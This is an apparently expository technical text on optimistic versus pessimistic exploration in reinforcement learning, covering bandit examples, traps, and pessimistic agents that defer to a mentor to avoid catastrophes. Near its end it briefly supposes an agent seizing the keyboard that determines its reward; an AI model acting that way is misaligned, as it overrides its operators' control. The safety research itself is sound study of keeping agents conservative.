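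Suppose an optimistic agent considers two probabilities of rain possible, 0.3 and 0.6. One bet pays 1 if it rains and costs 1.2 if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.6 its expected gain is 0.12, so the agent accepts. Another bet pays 1 if it stays dry and costs 1.2 if it rains. At 0.3 its expected gain is 0.34, so the agent accepts this one too. Together the two bets lose 0.2 whether or not it rains, and no strictly rational agent would take both.

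Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent in an unknown environment faces a long sequence of bets rather than several at once, and that it often sees a bet's outcome only if it accepts the bet. What it learns early can help it later. They consider the strict axioms right for an agent that can plan its whole life in advance, and the weaker ones right for an agent that can plan only a short way ahead.

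This defence applies only when an agent learns something by betting that it would not learn otherwise. An agent sees the weather whether or not it bets on it, and Sunehag and Hutter note that people usually combine several sets of probabilities cautiously for passive prediction. Swapping the roles of acceptance and rejection in the axioms gives a pessimist, who accepts a bet only if *every* set of probabilities favours it. The axioms therefore don't favour either attitude. The reason to prefer optimism is the need to gather evidence, and this holds only where the agent can do so without unacceptable losses.

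The weaker standard still excludes some behaviour. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain picks the first, even though the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimistic agent never does this. Sunehag and Hutter classify agents with phases of pure exploration, such as BayesExp, as irrational for the same reason.

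They also combine optimism with Bayesian learning in a version of AIXI that has a finite set of priors and follows the policy with the highest value under any of the resulting mixtures. In the two-lever class, adding a second prior that gives model 2 a weight of 1/2 makes the agent try B immediately, whatever the other prior is. The gap goes to zero if every mixture gives the true model some weight and if, from some step onward, the best value in at least one mixture is no lower than the true optimum. Using several priors reduces the dependence on any one of them, but someone still has to choose a set that includes an optimistic prior.

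### Refutations that never end

The proof for deterministic classes relies on there being a last refutation. An infinite class need not have one.

Let lever A always pay 1/2. In model $k$, for $k=0,1,2,\dots$, lever B pays 0 for the first $k$ pulls and 1 on every pull after that. In the true environment, which also belongs to the class, B always pays 0. Under model 0, B always pays 1, so the optimist pulls B and gets 0. This refutes model 0, but under model 1, B pays 1 from the next pull onward. After $n$ unrewarded pulls, model $n$ makes the same prediction. The optimist therefore pulls B forever and earns nothing, while A would have paid 1/2 at every step.

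Convergence fails here, even in the weak sense, because the gap is 1/2 at every step under any discount. If the class contained only models 0 to 9 and the true environment, the agent would give up B after ten pulls and lose 5 units of reward in total.

An agent that pulls B with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and stays with B once B gives a reward, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, so the class itself does not explain the failure. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but this class is far easier. The pessimistic rule has the opposite problem with these levers, which a later section discusses.

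Sunehag and Hutter address this by having the agent admit models slowly. The agent starts with a finite set of models and acts optimistically within it. It counts the steps at which its current models have disagreed about the chosen policy, and adds the next model from a fixed list only while that count is below a budget $N(t)$, which grows without limit. In deterministic classes, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if it also never admits more than $N(t)$ models by step $t$ and $N(t)/t$ goes to zero. They prove this in detail for an agent that looks only one step ahead, and explain how it extends to longer horizons.

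With the unlocking levers, each new model leads the agent to pull B once without reward. Suppose the initial set contains only the environment in which B never gives a reward, and the agent then adds models 0, 1, 2 and so on.

| Budget $N(t)$ | Wasted pulls in a million steps, if B never pays | Steps before the agent unlocks B, if model 30 is true |
|---|---|---|
| $\log_2 t$ | About 20 | Billions |
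| $\sqrt{t}$ | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

A slow budget wastes fewer pulls but makes the agent wait longer for the true model, and the agent can't know in advance how long that wait will be. With the logarithmic budget, the agent tests B at roughly steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. As we saw earlier, tests at such fixed dates give weak optimality but neither strong optimality nor optimality in mean. The remedy is weaker still for stochastic classes, because nobody knows how long a new model will go on disagreeing with the others. Sunehag and Hutter say that they cannot choose a budget that guarantees a vanishing average error.

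*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) describes a similar failure in MDPs with finitely many states. UCRL, a standard optimistic algorithm, assumes that states it has never visited give the highest possible reward, and that it can reach them with the highest plausible probability. But designers often list states that cannot occur. In the video game Breakout, for example, the listed states may include a wall with a hole in its middle, which cannot arise in play that starts from a solid wall. Each failed attempt to reach such a state lowers the plausible probability of success, but never to zero. UCRL maximises long-run average reward, which does not depend on how many attempts it takes to reach the state. It therefore keeps trying, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

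Discounting would limit the damage. Suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ can earn 0.5 per step safely, or earn nothing while it tries to reach a state that pays 1 forever. Trying is worthwhile only while the agent finds it plausible that each attempt has a chance of success above 1/9, so it soon stops.

Fruit and colleagues repair UCRL with a method similar to the slow admission of models. At step $t$, their algorithm treats a move to an unvisited state as impossible if the agent has tried the action more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching that state, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and four actions, the limit at step one million is about 158 tries. The limit rises with time, so the algorithm later treats the move as possible again. Regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt{t}$, provided the agent starts in a part of the MDP where it can always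 return to any state it leaves.

### Levers worth pulling only for what they reveal

An optimistic agent tries an action only if that action might be the best. It ignores actions that are certainly inferior, even if they would reveal which of the others is best.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, show the cost of this in a *linear bandit*. In such a problem, each lever is a known pair of numbers $(a,b)$ and pays $a\theta_1+b\theta_2$ on average, plus random noise. The agent knows the levers but not $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, which is in fact $(1,0)$. There are three levers:

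- $(1,0)$, which pays 1 on average and is the best;
- $(0,1)$, which pays 0;
- $(1-\varepsilon,\,8\alpha\varepsilon)$, which pays $1-\varepsilon$ and is almost as good as the best.

Here $\varepsilon$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how wide a range of values for $\theta$ the optimist considers plausible. The agent soon learns that $\theta_1$ is about 1. The near-best lever would then be better than $(1,0)$ if $\theta_2$ were above $1/(8\alpha)$, so the agent has to rule that out. It can either pull $(0,1)$ to measure $\theta_2$ directly, or pull the near-best lever and try to detect a difference of $\varepsilon$ in its average reward. With noise of standard deviation 1, the agent needs about $2\ln n/d^2$ pulls to tell apart two averages that differ by $d$, reliably enough for $n$ steps. For $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the two methods compare as follows.

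| Lever the agent uses | Difference to detect | Pulls needed | Loss per pull | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 1/16 | $512\ln n$ | 1 | $512\ln n$ |
| Near-best lever | 0.0001 | $200{,}000{,}000\ln n$ | 0.0001 | $20{,}000\ln n$ |

The optimist abandons the lower-regret method too early. After $4\alpha\ln n$ pulls of $(0,1)$, here $8\ln n$, the highest plausible reward of that lever has fallen to 1, the reward of the best lever. By then the agent has only a sixty-fourth of the evidence it needs, and it must get the rest from the near-best lever. Its regret is eventually of order $\ln n/\varepsilon$, while the best achievable regret is $128\alpha^2\ln n$ for small $\varepsilon$. The ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue that Thompson sampling fails in the same way.

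The optimist loses only efficiency here. Its regret has a larger constant factor but still grows logarithmically, so the fraction of steps on which it pulls an inferior lever goes to zero.

A starker example is the *cheating code*, found in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), among other places. Suppose that 1,023 of 1,024 levers give a reward of 0.9 and one gives 1, without noise. Ten further levers give 0 or 0.5, and their rewards encode the number of the best lever in binary. An agent that reads the code loses at most 10 units of reward. The optimist never pulls a code lever, because no model gives one a reward above 0.5. It tries the ordinary levers one by one and may lose 102 units.

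Optimism does better, however, if the ordinary levers differ by less. If the inferior ones yield 0.999, the optimist loses at most about 1 unit, while an agent that reads the code still loses at least 5. Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, make this objection in general form. They consider an oracle that knows the truth and pulls the levers in the proportions that are best in the long run. In the linear bandit above, this oracle would spend roughly its first 4,300 steps entirely on the lever that yields 0. The optimist, which would mostly lose only 0.0001 per mistake, would stay ahead for about 90 million steps. Jun and Zhang also report that, in an experiment by other researchers, an algorithm with the best possible long-run regret did worse than an optimistic one for about 2,000 steps. An agent with a short life may therefore do better with optimism, even where optimism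 is not asymptotically optimal.

Their algorithm, CROP, works out what it would take to confirm the *least* favourable plausible model. Suppose the levers give noisy rewards with the following averages.

| Model | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 | Lever 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

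The optimist pulls lever 1, where models 1 and 3 differ by only 0.03. CROP selects model 3, which has the lowest maximum reward, and pulls lever 5, where model 3 differs from both others by 0.25. If model 3 is true, these pulls eliminate models 1 and 2. Otherwise they eliminate model 3, and CROP moves on to model 2. CROP's "pessimism" differs from maximin because it uses the unfavourable model to choose experiments rather than rating policies by their worst case.

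Later algorithms also weigh the information gained from a pull against the reward it is expected to give up. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that its methods did much better than both a standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling in simulations of the three-lever bandit.

### The optimist's trap

Pulls that an agent can't undo are a much worse problem than wasted pulls. Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky lever gives 0.6 at every pull in one model, but in nine other models the first pull leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does next. The optimist pulls the risky lever because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and in nine of the ten models it never gets any reward again.

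A Bayesian agent would pull the risky lever only if it gave the favourable model a weight above 5/6. The optimist would pull it even if there were a million ruinous models and a single favourable one that offered only 0.501. Giving the favourable model a low prior probability doesn't help, because the stochastic version drops models only on evidence from the history, and there is no evidence at the first step.

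The theorem's convergence result and error bound both still hold, even though the optimist doesn't survive. As in the heaven and hell example, the value gap is zero from step 2 onward, and the optimist has made only one bad step, while the bound allows about 414. Regret, however, grows by half a unit per step, which is why results about regret have to exclude traps. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, point out that no regret guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, because the agent may end up in a state from which it can't reach the good rewards.

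Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge the weakness in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (2013), where they write that assuming the best of all possible worlds carries "big risks" and contrast it with the strong human aversion to large losses. In their 2015 article, they suggest ruling out dangerous actions before choosing optimistically among the rest.

The optimistic agent here had a safe choice, unlike an agent facing heaven and hell. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 in all ten models, so the agent could have guaranteed itself that much without learning anything.

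## The pessimistic answer: assume the worst plausible model and ask a mentor

A pessimistic agent would have pulled the safe lever. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that rates each policy by its lowest value in any plausible model. Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so they gave it a mentor, a trusted policy that can act in its place. They proved that the agent's value comes to at least match the mentor's, while the chance of asking for help goes to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before.

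Heger used worst-case planning long before this agent, in 1994, for MDPs with known rules. Gaskett reported in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments. Later methods consider the worst case only over small errors in the transition probabilities. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent must explore to know all those probabilities even roughly, and must have visited every failure state it is supposed to avoid. Their agent works with any countable model class, and what happens next in its environment may depend on the whole history.

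### Ranking the models

The agent has a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic it is. At each step it does the following:

1. It sorts the models by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. It takes models from the top of the list until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
3. It finds each policy's lowest value among the models in the set, and picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

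In symbols, the agent picks

$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

The *pessimistic value* of a policy is its lowest value under any model in the set. The agent takes the first action of the chosen policy, then repeats the calculation at the next step. The set is always finite, because finitely many models are enough to cover any share of belief below 1.

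In the earlier example, the safe lever gives 0.5, and the risky lever gives 0.6 in one model and ruins the agent in nine others. Suppose the favourable model has a weight of 0.91 and each ruinous model has 0.01. With $\beta=0.9$, the set contains only the favourable model, and the agent pulls the risky lever. With $\beta=0.95$, five ruinous models enter the set, the risky lever's pessimistic value drops to 0, and the agent pulls the safe one. A Bayesian agent with the same beliefs would pull the risky lever in both cases, because it weights each model's value by its probability. The pessimistic agent uses the worst value among the models in its set, regardless of their weights, and ignores every model outside it.

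Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which Cohen and Hutter name as their direct inspiration, uses a maximum instead of the minimum and an arbitrary finite set of models instead of $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The optimistic agent tests a wrong model by acting on it. If a pessimistic agent believes a model that wrongly predicts an action will go badly, it avoids that action and never collects the evidence that would refute the prediction.

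### When the agent defers

The mentor supplies that evidence. The mentor may be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe and would like to improve on. The agent can't compute the mentor's policy, but it has a countable class of *mentor-models*, each of which is a possible policy for the mentor. It updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer at step $t$, the agent goes through these steps:

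1. It draws one mentor-model $\hat\pi$ and one environment $\hat\nu$ at random from its two posteriors.
2. It calculates $X_t=V_{\hat\nu}^{\hat\pi}(h_{<t})$, the value of acting like that mentor in that environment.
3. It calculates $Y_t$, the highest pessimistic value that any policy has.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It lets the mentor choose the action if $X_t>Y_t+Z_t$, or if $Y_t=0$. Otherwise it acts by itself.

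The agent must value the mentor in a sampled environment. If it used the pessimistic value instead, no mentor could score above $Y_t$, which is the maximum over all policies, and the agent would defer only when $Y_t$ was 0. Drawing the environment from the posterior, as Thompson sampling does, means that any model that keeps some weight can still be drawn, and can lead the agent to defer if the mentor's value under it is high enough. The random number $Z_t$ makes deferral more likely when the mentor's apparent advantage is larger. With the uniform choice, an apparent advantage of 0.1 leads to deferral 5 per cent of the time.

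In the example with $\beta=0.95$, suppose the agent knows that the mentor would pull the risky lever. It draws the favourable model with probability 0.91, sees an advantage of 0.1, and defers on about one step in 22. If the mentor then pulls the lever and gets 0.6, that reward rules out all nine ruinous models, and the agent pulls the risky lever by itself from then on.

Cohen and Hutter call $Y_t=0$ the *zero condition*, which means that every available policy earns nothing in some plausible model. An agent that faces heaven and hell with both models in its set meets this condition, so it hands the first move to the mentor. To ensure that the zero condition arises only finitely often, they assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The models may still predict rewards of zero.

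### Matching the mentor

The performance theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model class contains the true environment $\mu$, with positive prior weight.
- The class of mentor-models contains the mentor's true policy $\pi^m$, also with positive prior weight.
- The discount is geometric, and real rewards stay above a fixed positive number.

It requires neither an MDP nor an ergodic environment, and it covers every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The theorem states that, with probability 1 along the agent's own history,

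$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0,$$

and that the probability of deferring at step $t$ goes to zero. Here $\pi^\beta$ is the policy the agent follows when it acts by itself.

The theorem compares the agent's value with the mentor's, rather than with the optimal value as asymptotic optimality does. Suppose the mentor always pulls a lever that gives 0.5 when another lever gives 0.9. An agent that copies the mentor forever meets the theorem's standard, yet its value stays 0.4 below the optimum at every step. As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as matching its mentor.

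The agent may do better than its mentor. In an example from the paper, the action heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads exceeds one half for every $\beta$. The example shows that an agent need not become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approaches 1, as they had wondered it might.

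The proof assumes that the mentor stays ahead by a fixed margin, $7\varepsilon$, at infinitely many steps, and derives a contradiction:

1. Every model either loses all its weight or comes to predict correctly what follows from the agent's own behaviour. The models in the agent's set therefore become accurate about that behaviour.
2. The true environment and the mentor's true policy both keep some weight. The agent therefore goes on drawing them, sees that the mentor is ahead, and defers with a probability that stays above a positive level.
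3. Because it keeps deferring, its models also become accurate about following the mentor for one step, then for two steps in a row, and so on up to any number $k$.
4. If the mentor's advantage came from those $k$ steps, "copy the mentor for $k$ steps, then act as usual" would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's policy. But the agent maximises pessimistic value, so the advantage must come later.
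5. Rewards more than $k$ steps away carry a total weight of only $\gamma^k$. The argument needs this weight to be at least $3\varepsilon$ for every $k$, which is impossible. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it fails from $k=34$ on.

Once the agent matches the mentor, a sampled mentor seldom looks much better than the pessimistic value, and deferral dies out.

### Plans that the agent abandons

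Steps 2 and 4 of this proof assume that the policy the agent follows has the highest pessimistic value. This doesn't follow from the definitions, which say only that the *plan* made at step $t$ has the highest pessimistic value at step $t$. The agent makes a new plan at every step, so it may not carry out the earlier one.

One example is a game played in rounds of two steps. The first step gives a reward of 0.2 whether the agent passes or enters. If it passes, the second step gives 0.4. If it enters, a fair coin is tossed, and the agent may take 0.3 or bet. In model 1 the bet gives 1 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and in model 2 it gives 0.1 after heads and 1 after tails. Model 1 is true, both models have a weight of 1/2, $\beta$ is above 1/2, and $\gamma=0.5$. The mentor always passes, but would take the 0.3 if he had to choose after the coin toss, and the agent knows this.

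Before the coin lands, the plan "enter and bet, whatever the coin shows" gives 0.55 on average in *both* models, so the agent enters. After heads, the bet gives only 0.1 in model 2, and after tails it gives only 0.1 in model 1, so the agent takes the 0.3 instead. Betting would reveal which model is true, but at this discount the later gain is too small to change the choice. In the next round the agent makes the same plan and abandons it again.

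| At the start of each round | Value |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic value of the agent's plan | 0.325 |
| True value of the mentor's policy | 0.267 |
| True value of what the agent does | 0.233 |

The agent compares the mentor with a plan that it won't carry out, so it never defers and always does worse than the mentor. This game satisfies all the listed assumptions, so the theorem needs a further condition. The proof works if the agent's actual policy attains, in the limit, the pessimistic value that the agent calculates. The algorithm in the paper's appendix would handle this game correctly, because it takes the minimum over models separately at each planning step. Under that calculation, entering is worth only 0.3 in the second step, so the agent passes.

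### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns only the agent's next action, so abandoned plans don't affect it. An *event* $E$ is any set of histories that end with an action, and $E$ happens when the agent's history enters that set. "The red button has just been pressed" is an event, and so is "the action just taken will probably kill everyone."

The theorem needs a richer model class than the performance theorem does. For every event $E$ it covers, the class must contain an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true one until $E$ happens and gives a reward of zero forever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If the limits allow any polynomial running time, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time, because a program for $\mu_E$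 only has to run the true environment and check at each step whether $E$ has happened.

Let $w(\mu_E)$ be the prior weight of this environment. The probability that the agent *never* causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

To keep the risk below $\delta$, designers can therefore set $1-\beta$ to $\delta\,w(\mu_E)$. With the remaining probability, either $E$ never happens or the mentor makes it happen first. Designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent or know its definition, but they need some idea of how complex it is.

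The proof uses the fact that $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays constant until then. As in the self-optimising theorem, the weight of the true environment falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its prior value with probability at most $1/c$. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the agent's set for as long as $E$ has not happened. Any policy that starts by causing $E$ then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent prefers any policy with a positive value. If there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor decides.

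This makes good use of the untested threat of hell behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. For every event that a short enough computation can detect, the class contains a model in which that event leads to hell. Because the agent takes the minimum over the models in its set, it heeds all the threats in that set at once.

The agent's protection against catastrophe depends on the model-class assumption. If all ten of an agent's models describe an action as harmless, the agent will take it at any $\beta$, even if the designers consider it a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter note that complexity classes are just a convenient choice. Any class works if, for each model and each event of concern, it contains a version of that model in which the event ends all reward.

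Designers must choose the event first and then $\beta$, because no $\beta$ below 1 excludes every unprecedented event at once. Some unprecedented events are unavoidable. For example, the arrival of step one million is unprecedented, and it happens whatever the agent does. If the agent's set still contains the model in which reward ends at that point, every action has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent defers and the mentor takes the step. The next reward refutes the model. Similarly, once the mentor has pressed a red button and rewards have continued, the theorem no longer rules out the agent pressing it.

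The theorem also covers only actions that cause the event *immediately*. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), replies that "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$" is itself an event, which happens at the moment of the action. He adds that this event may be harder to compute than $E$, so the theorem may not cover it.

The first corollary is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check with little enough computation whether the mentor would ever take a given action. Cohen and Hutter call this principle "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The second corollary is that causing an unprecedented event is probably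 not useful to the agent even as a means to something else, because no plan has a positive pessimistic value from the point where it causes the event.

### Is the safe agent still useful?

The bound requires $\beta$ to be very close to 1. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $\beta$ to be at least $0.99999$. If its weight is $2^{-100}$, $1-\beta$ must be about $8\times10^{-33}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that the prior weight matters less than it seems, since the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time and use the resulting posterior as its prior. This helps to the extent that the true environment gains weight over its rivals. But it doesn't increase the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$, because the ratio between them stays fixed until $E$ happens. If $\mu_E$ started with a thousandth of the weight of $\mu$, it can never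 have more than about a thousandth of the total weight before then.

An agent with such a $\beta$ treats a vast number of models as plausible, and many of them wrongly predict that harmless novelties will turn out badly. Cohen concedes in his post that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. It would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never become much better than a human at collecting reward. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah doubts that one method can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He takes Cohen to be admitting that a safe agent may always defer to its mentor.

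If the performance theorem's extra condition holds, the agent can't keep deferring at a fixed rate forever, whatever $\beta$ is. But the theorem doesn't bound how quickly the chance of deferring falls, and it could stay close to 1 for longer than anyone would run the agent. Shah also summarised the theorem as showing that the agent asks the mentor only finitely many times, which is stronger than the actual result. An agent that deferred with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the same schedule as the random tests of lever B, would almost surely ask infinitely many times.

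Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform a human mentor. They ask how often people fail to notice and exploit a pattern that is 99 per cent likely to be real, given what they have observed. Their hesitant answer is "very often", and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should exploit those patterns. The argument is plausible at 99 per cent, but fewer patterns are 99.999 per cent likely to be real, and almost none may be likely enough for an agent pessimistic enough to guard against a complex catastrophe.

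The post suggests that avoiding some dangers takes much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two models of its reward. In one, reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. If the agent gives the keyboard model enough weight, it has a reason to seize the keyboard. The satisfaction model predicts that this would leave the operators dissatisfied, which limits the value a pessimist with both models in its set can give the plan. The satisfaction model probably has substantial weight, so a moderate $\beta$ would include it. The paper calls its own version of this argument only a plausible motivation, and the argument depends on the satisfaction model being in the set.

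In an exchange that *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies* reproduces, Rubi J. Hudson objected that the system is only as safe as its mentor, so it is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen answered that none of the theorems requires such knowledge. The mentor only has to *act* safely, which people can often do without being able to define safety. He added that, by the corollary about usefulness, the agent itself will not aim at a catastrophe even if the mentor would. Cohen is right about what the theorems assume, but a narrower version of Hudson's objection still holds. The theorem explicitly allows the mentor to cause the event. The agent also defers most readily when every option looks potentially ruinous, so the mentor has to act safely in exactly those situations.

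Cohen also grants that the agent relies on the truth being in its model class, that nobody could run it in its current form, and that training might take an enormously long time. He calls these "computer science problems, not philosophy problems". In his post, he is less confident about computation and warns that people may never find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results.

His doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023), *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, addresses part of this problem. Pessimism needs good estimates of uncertainty, and the thesis develops a faster way to compute them for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. The usual method's running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, while the new method's grows only slightly faster than linearly. The thesis also applies pessimism to an agent that only imitates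 a demonstrator, and so cannot be expected to outperform it. For this agent, an upper limit on an event's probability when the demonstrator acts implies an upper limit when the imitator acts instead.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a version that designers could train. An adversary learns a model of the world that must explain the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model does. Within that limit, the adversary makes the model's predictions of the agent's future rewards as low as it can. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try new actions without taking them in reality. Letting the model explain the past less well corresponds to raising $\beta$. The essay does not prove that the 2020 guarantees carry over to this version. They may not, because the adversary may fail to find the model that $\mu_E$ represents in the theory.

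The essay accepts that an agent can't act if the adversary can find a plausible disaster behind every action. One remedy is to add training data in which ordinary actions turned out fine. Another is to make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. It would then not have to worry about far-fetched harms from ordinary actions, such as taking a ferry. This should reduce needless caution, but it requires designers to name the dangers in advance. The main attraction of the 2020 agent was that they didn't have to do this. If pessimism still hampers the agent too much, the essay calls this a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one.

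## Pessimism built into the prior: the Golden Handcuffs agent

An agent can be pessimistic without taking a minimum over models. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a Bayesian agent that maximises ordinary expected value but whose prior allows for a reward far worse than any its environment actually gives. Like Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent, it hands control to a mentor when every option looks too dangerous. The theorems for the new agent also give a rate at which it catches up with its mentors and a limit on how often it needs them for safety.

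### Little to gain and much to lose

Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes models that give rewards as low as $-L$, for a large $L$ that the designers choose. The agent never receives a negative reward, so it becomes confident that familiar behaviour won't lead to one. If $L$ is 1,000, even a real reward of 0 is close to the top of the range. Like an employee whose pay is too good to leave, the agent therefore has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose.

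Suppose $L=1{,}000$ and a familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A new lever gives either 1 forever or −1,000 forever. The agent tries it only if the probability of the bad outcome is below 1 in 2,002. If the bad outcome were 0 forever, it would try the new lever at any probability below 1 in 2.

Designers can get the same effect by using an ordinary prior over rewards from 0 to 1 and compressing the real rewards into a narrow band at the top of that range. For $L=1{,}000$, the band runs from about 0.999 to 1.

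The new agent maximises an average over models instead of a minimum, so a policy that is best at one step is still best at the next. It therefore doesn't repeatedly make and abandon plans, which the 2020 agent can do.

### When a mentor acts

The agent can have several mentors, and each mentor $\tau$ has a fixed selection weight $w_\tau$. Unless a mentor is already in the middle of a longer turn, the agent does the following at step $t$:

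1. It calculates the highest value that any policy has in the mixture. If this is −1 or lower, it lets any one of the mentors choose the next action.
2. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, it instead draws a mentor at random, according to the weights, and hands over control for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps.
3. If neither happens, it takes the Bayes-optimal action itself.

The value check is there for safety. A value of −1 is impossible under the real rewards, so the agent can calculate one only if it assigns enough probability to rewards of $-L$. At $L=1{,}000$, a probability of about 0.002 that every future reward will be −1,000 is enough to bring the value down to −1.

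The random turns help the agent learn. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent starts one with probability 0.1 at step 1,000, when a turn lasts about 12 steps, and with probability 0.01 at step one million, when a turn lasts about 23. Turns have to get longer because a mentor's strategy may take many steps to start giving good rewards. The expected number of steps spent in random turns is at most about 345,000 in the first million (about a third) and at most about 52 million in the first billion (about 5 per cent).

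### Keeping up with the best mentor

The capability theorem assumes that the mixture gives the true environment $\mu$ a positive weight $w_\mu$ and that real rewards are never negative. It doesn't require an MDP or an ergodic environment. Write $\pi$ for the agent's overall policy, including the steps its mentors take. For any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, let $N_T$ be the number of steps $t\le T$ at which

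$$\max_{\tau}V_\mu^\tau(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\ge\varepsilon,$$

where the maximum covers all mentors with a selection weight of at least $\varepsilon/\log T$. The theorem states that the expected value of $N_T$, divided by $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, goes to zero. In other words, the agent nearly matches or beats the best of these mentors at all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The required weight shrinks as $T$ grows, so every mentor with a positive weight eventually counts.

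The proof uses the random turns to make the mixture accurate about the mentors. Over the agent's whole life, the expected sum of squared errors in its predictions of what follows from its own behaviour is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. That behaviour includes mentor $\tau$ taking over with probability $w_\tau t^{-1/3}$, so if the mixture were badly wrong about what follows when $\tau$ acts, part of that error would count towards this bounded total. The mixture must therefore become accurate about $\tau$ on most steps. The Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a mixture value as $\tau$, so it can't then do much worse than $\tau$ in the true environment.

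The exponent 1/3 balances two losses. If the agent started random turns with probability $t^{-a}$, the turns would take up about $T^{1-a}$ steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the bound on the squared errors about mentors would grow like $T^{2a}$. The exponents are equal at $a=1/3$, where both losses are of order $T^{2/3}$.

Ebtekar and Cohen call this result sublinear regret, but it differs from regret as defined earlier in two ways. First, each comparison starts from the history the agent has reached, as in the 2020 theorem, so a trap doesn't count against the agent afterwards. Second, the $T^{2/3}$ rate applies to the sum of *squared* shortfalls. For the plain sum, the same bound gives only about $T^{5/6}$, which is still sublinear.

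The constants in the bound are very large. With a single mentor, $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $w_\mu=2^{-20}$, the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is about 62 million times $T^{2/3}$. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$, and the bound improves on this trivial limit only after about $2\times10^{23}$ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show it.

### How often the agent loses confidence

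The expected number of steps at which the value check calls in a mentor, over the agent's entire life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $w_\mu=2^{-20}$, this is about 139,000 steps. At one decision per second, that would take about a day and a half.

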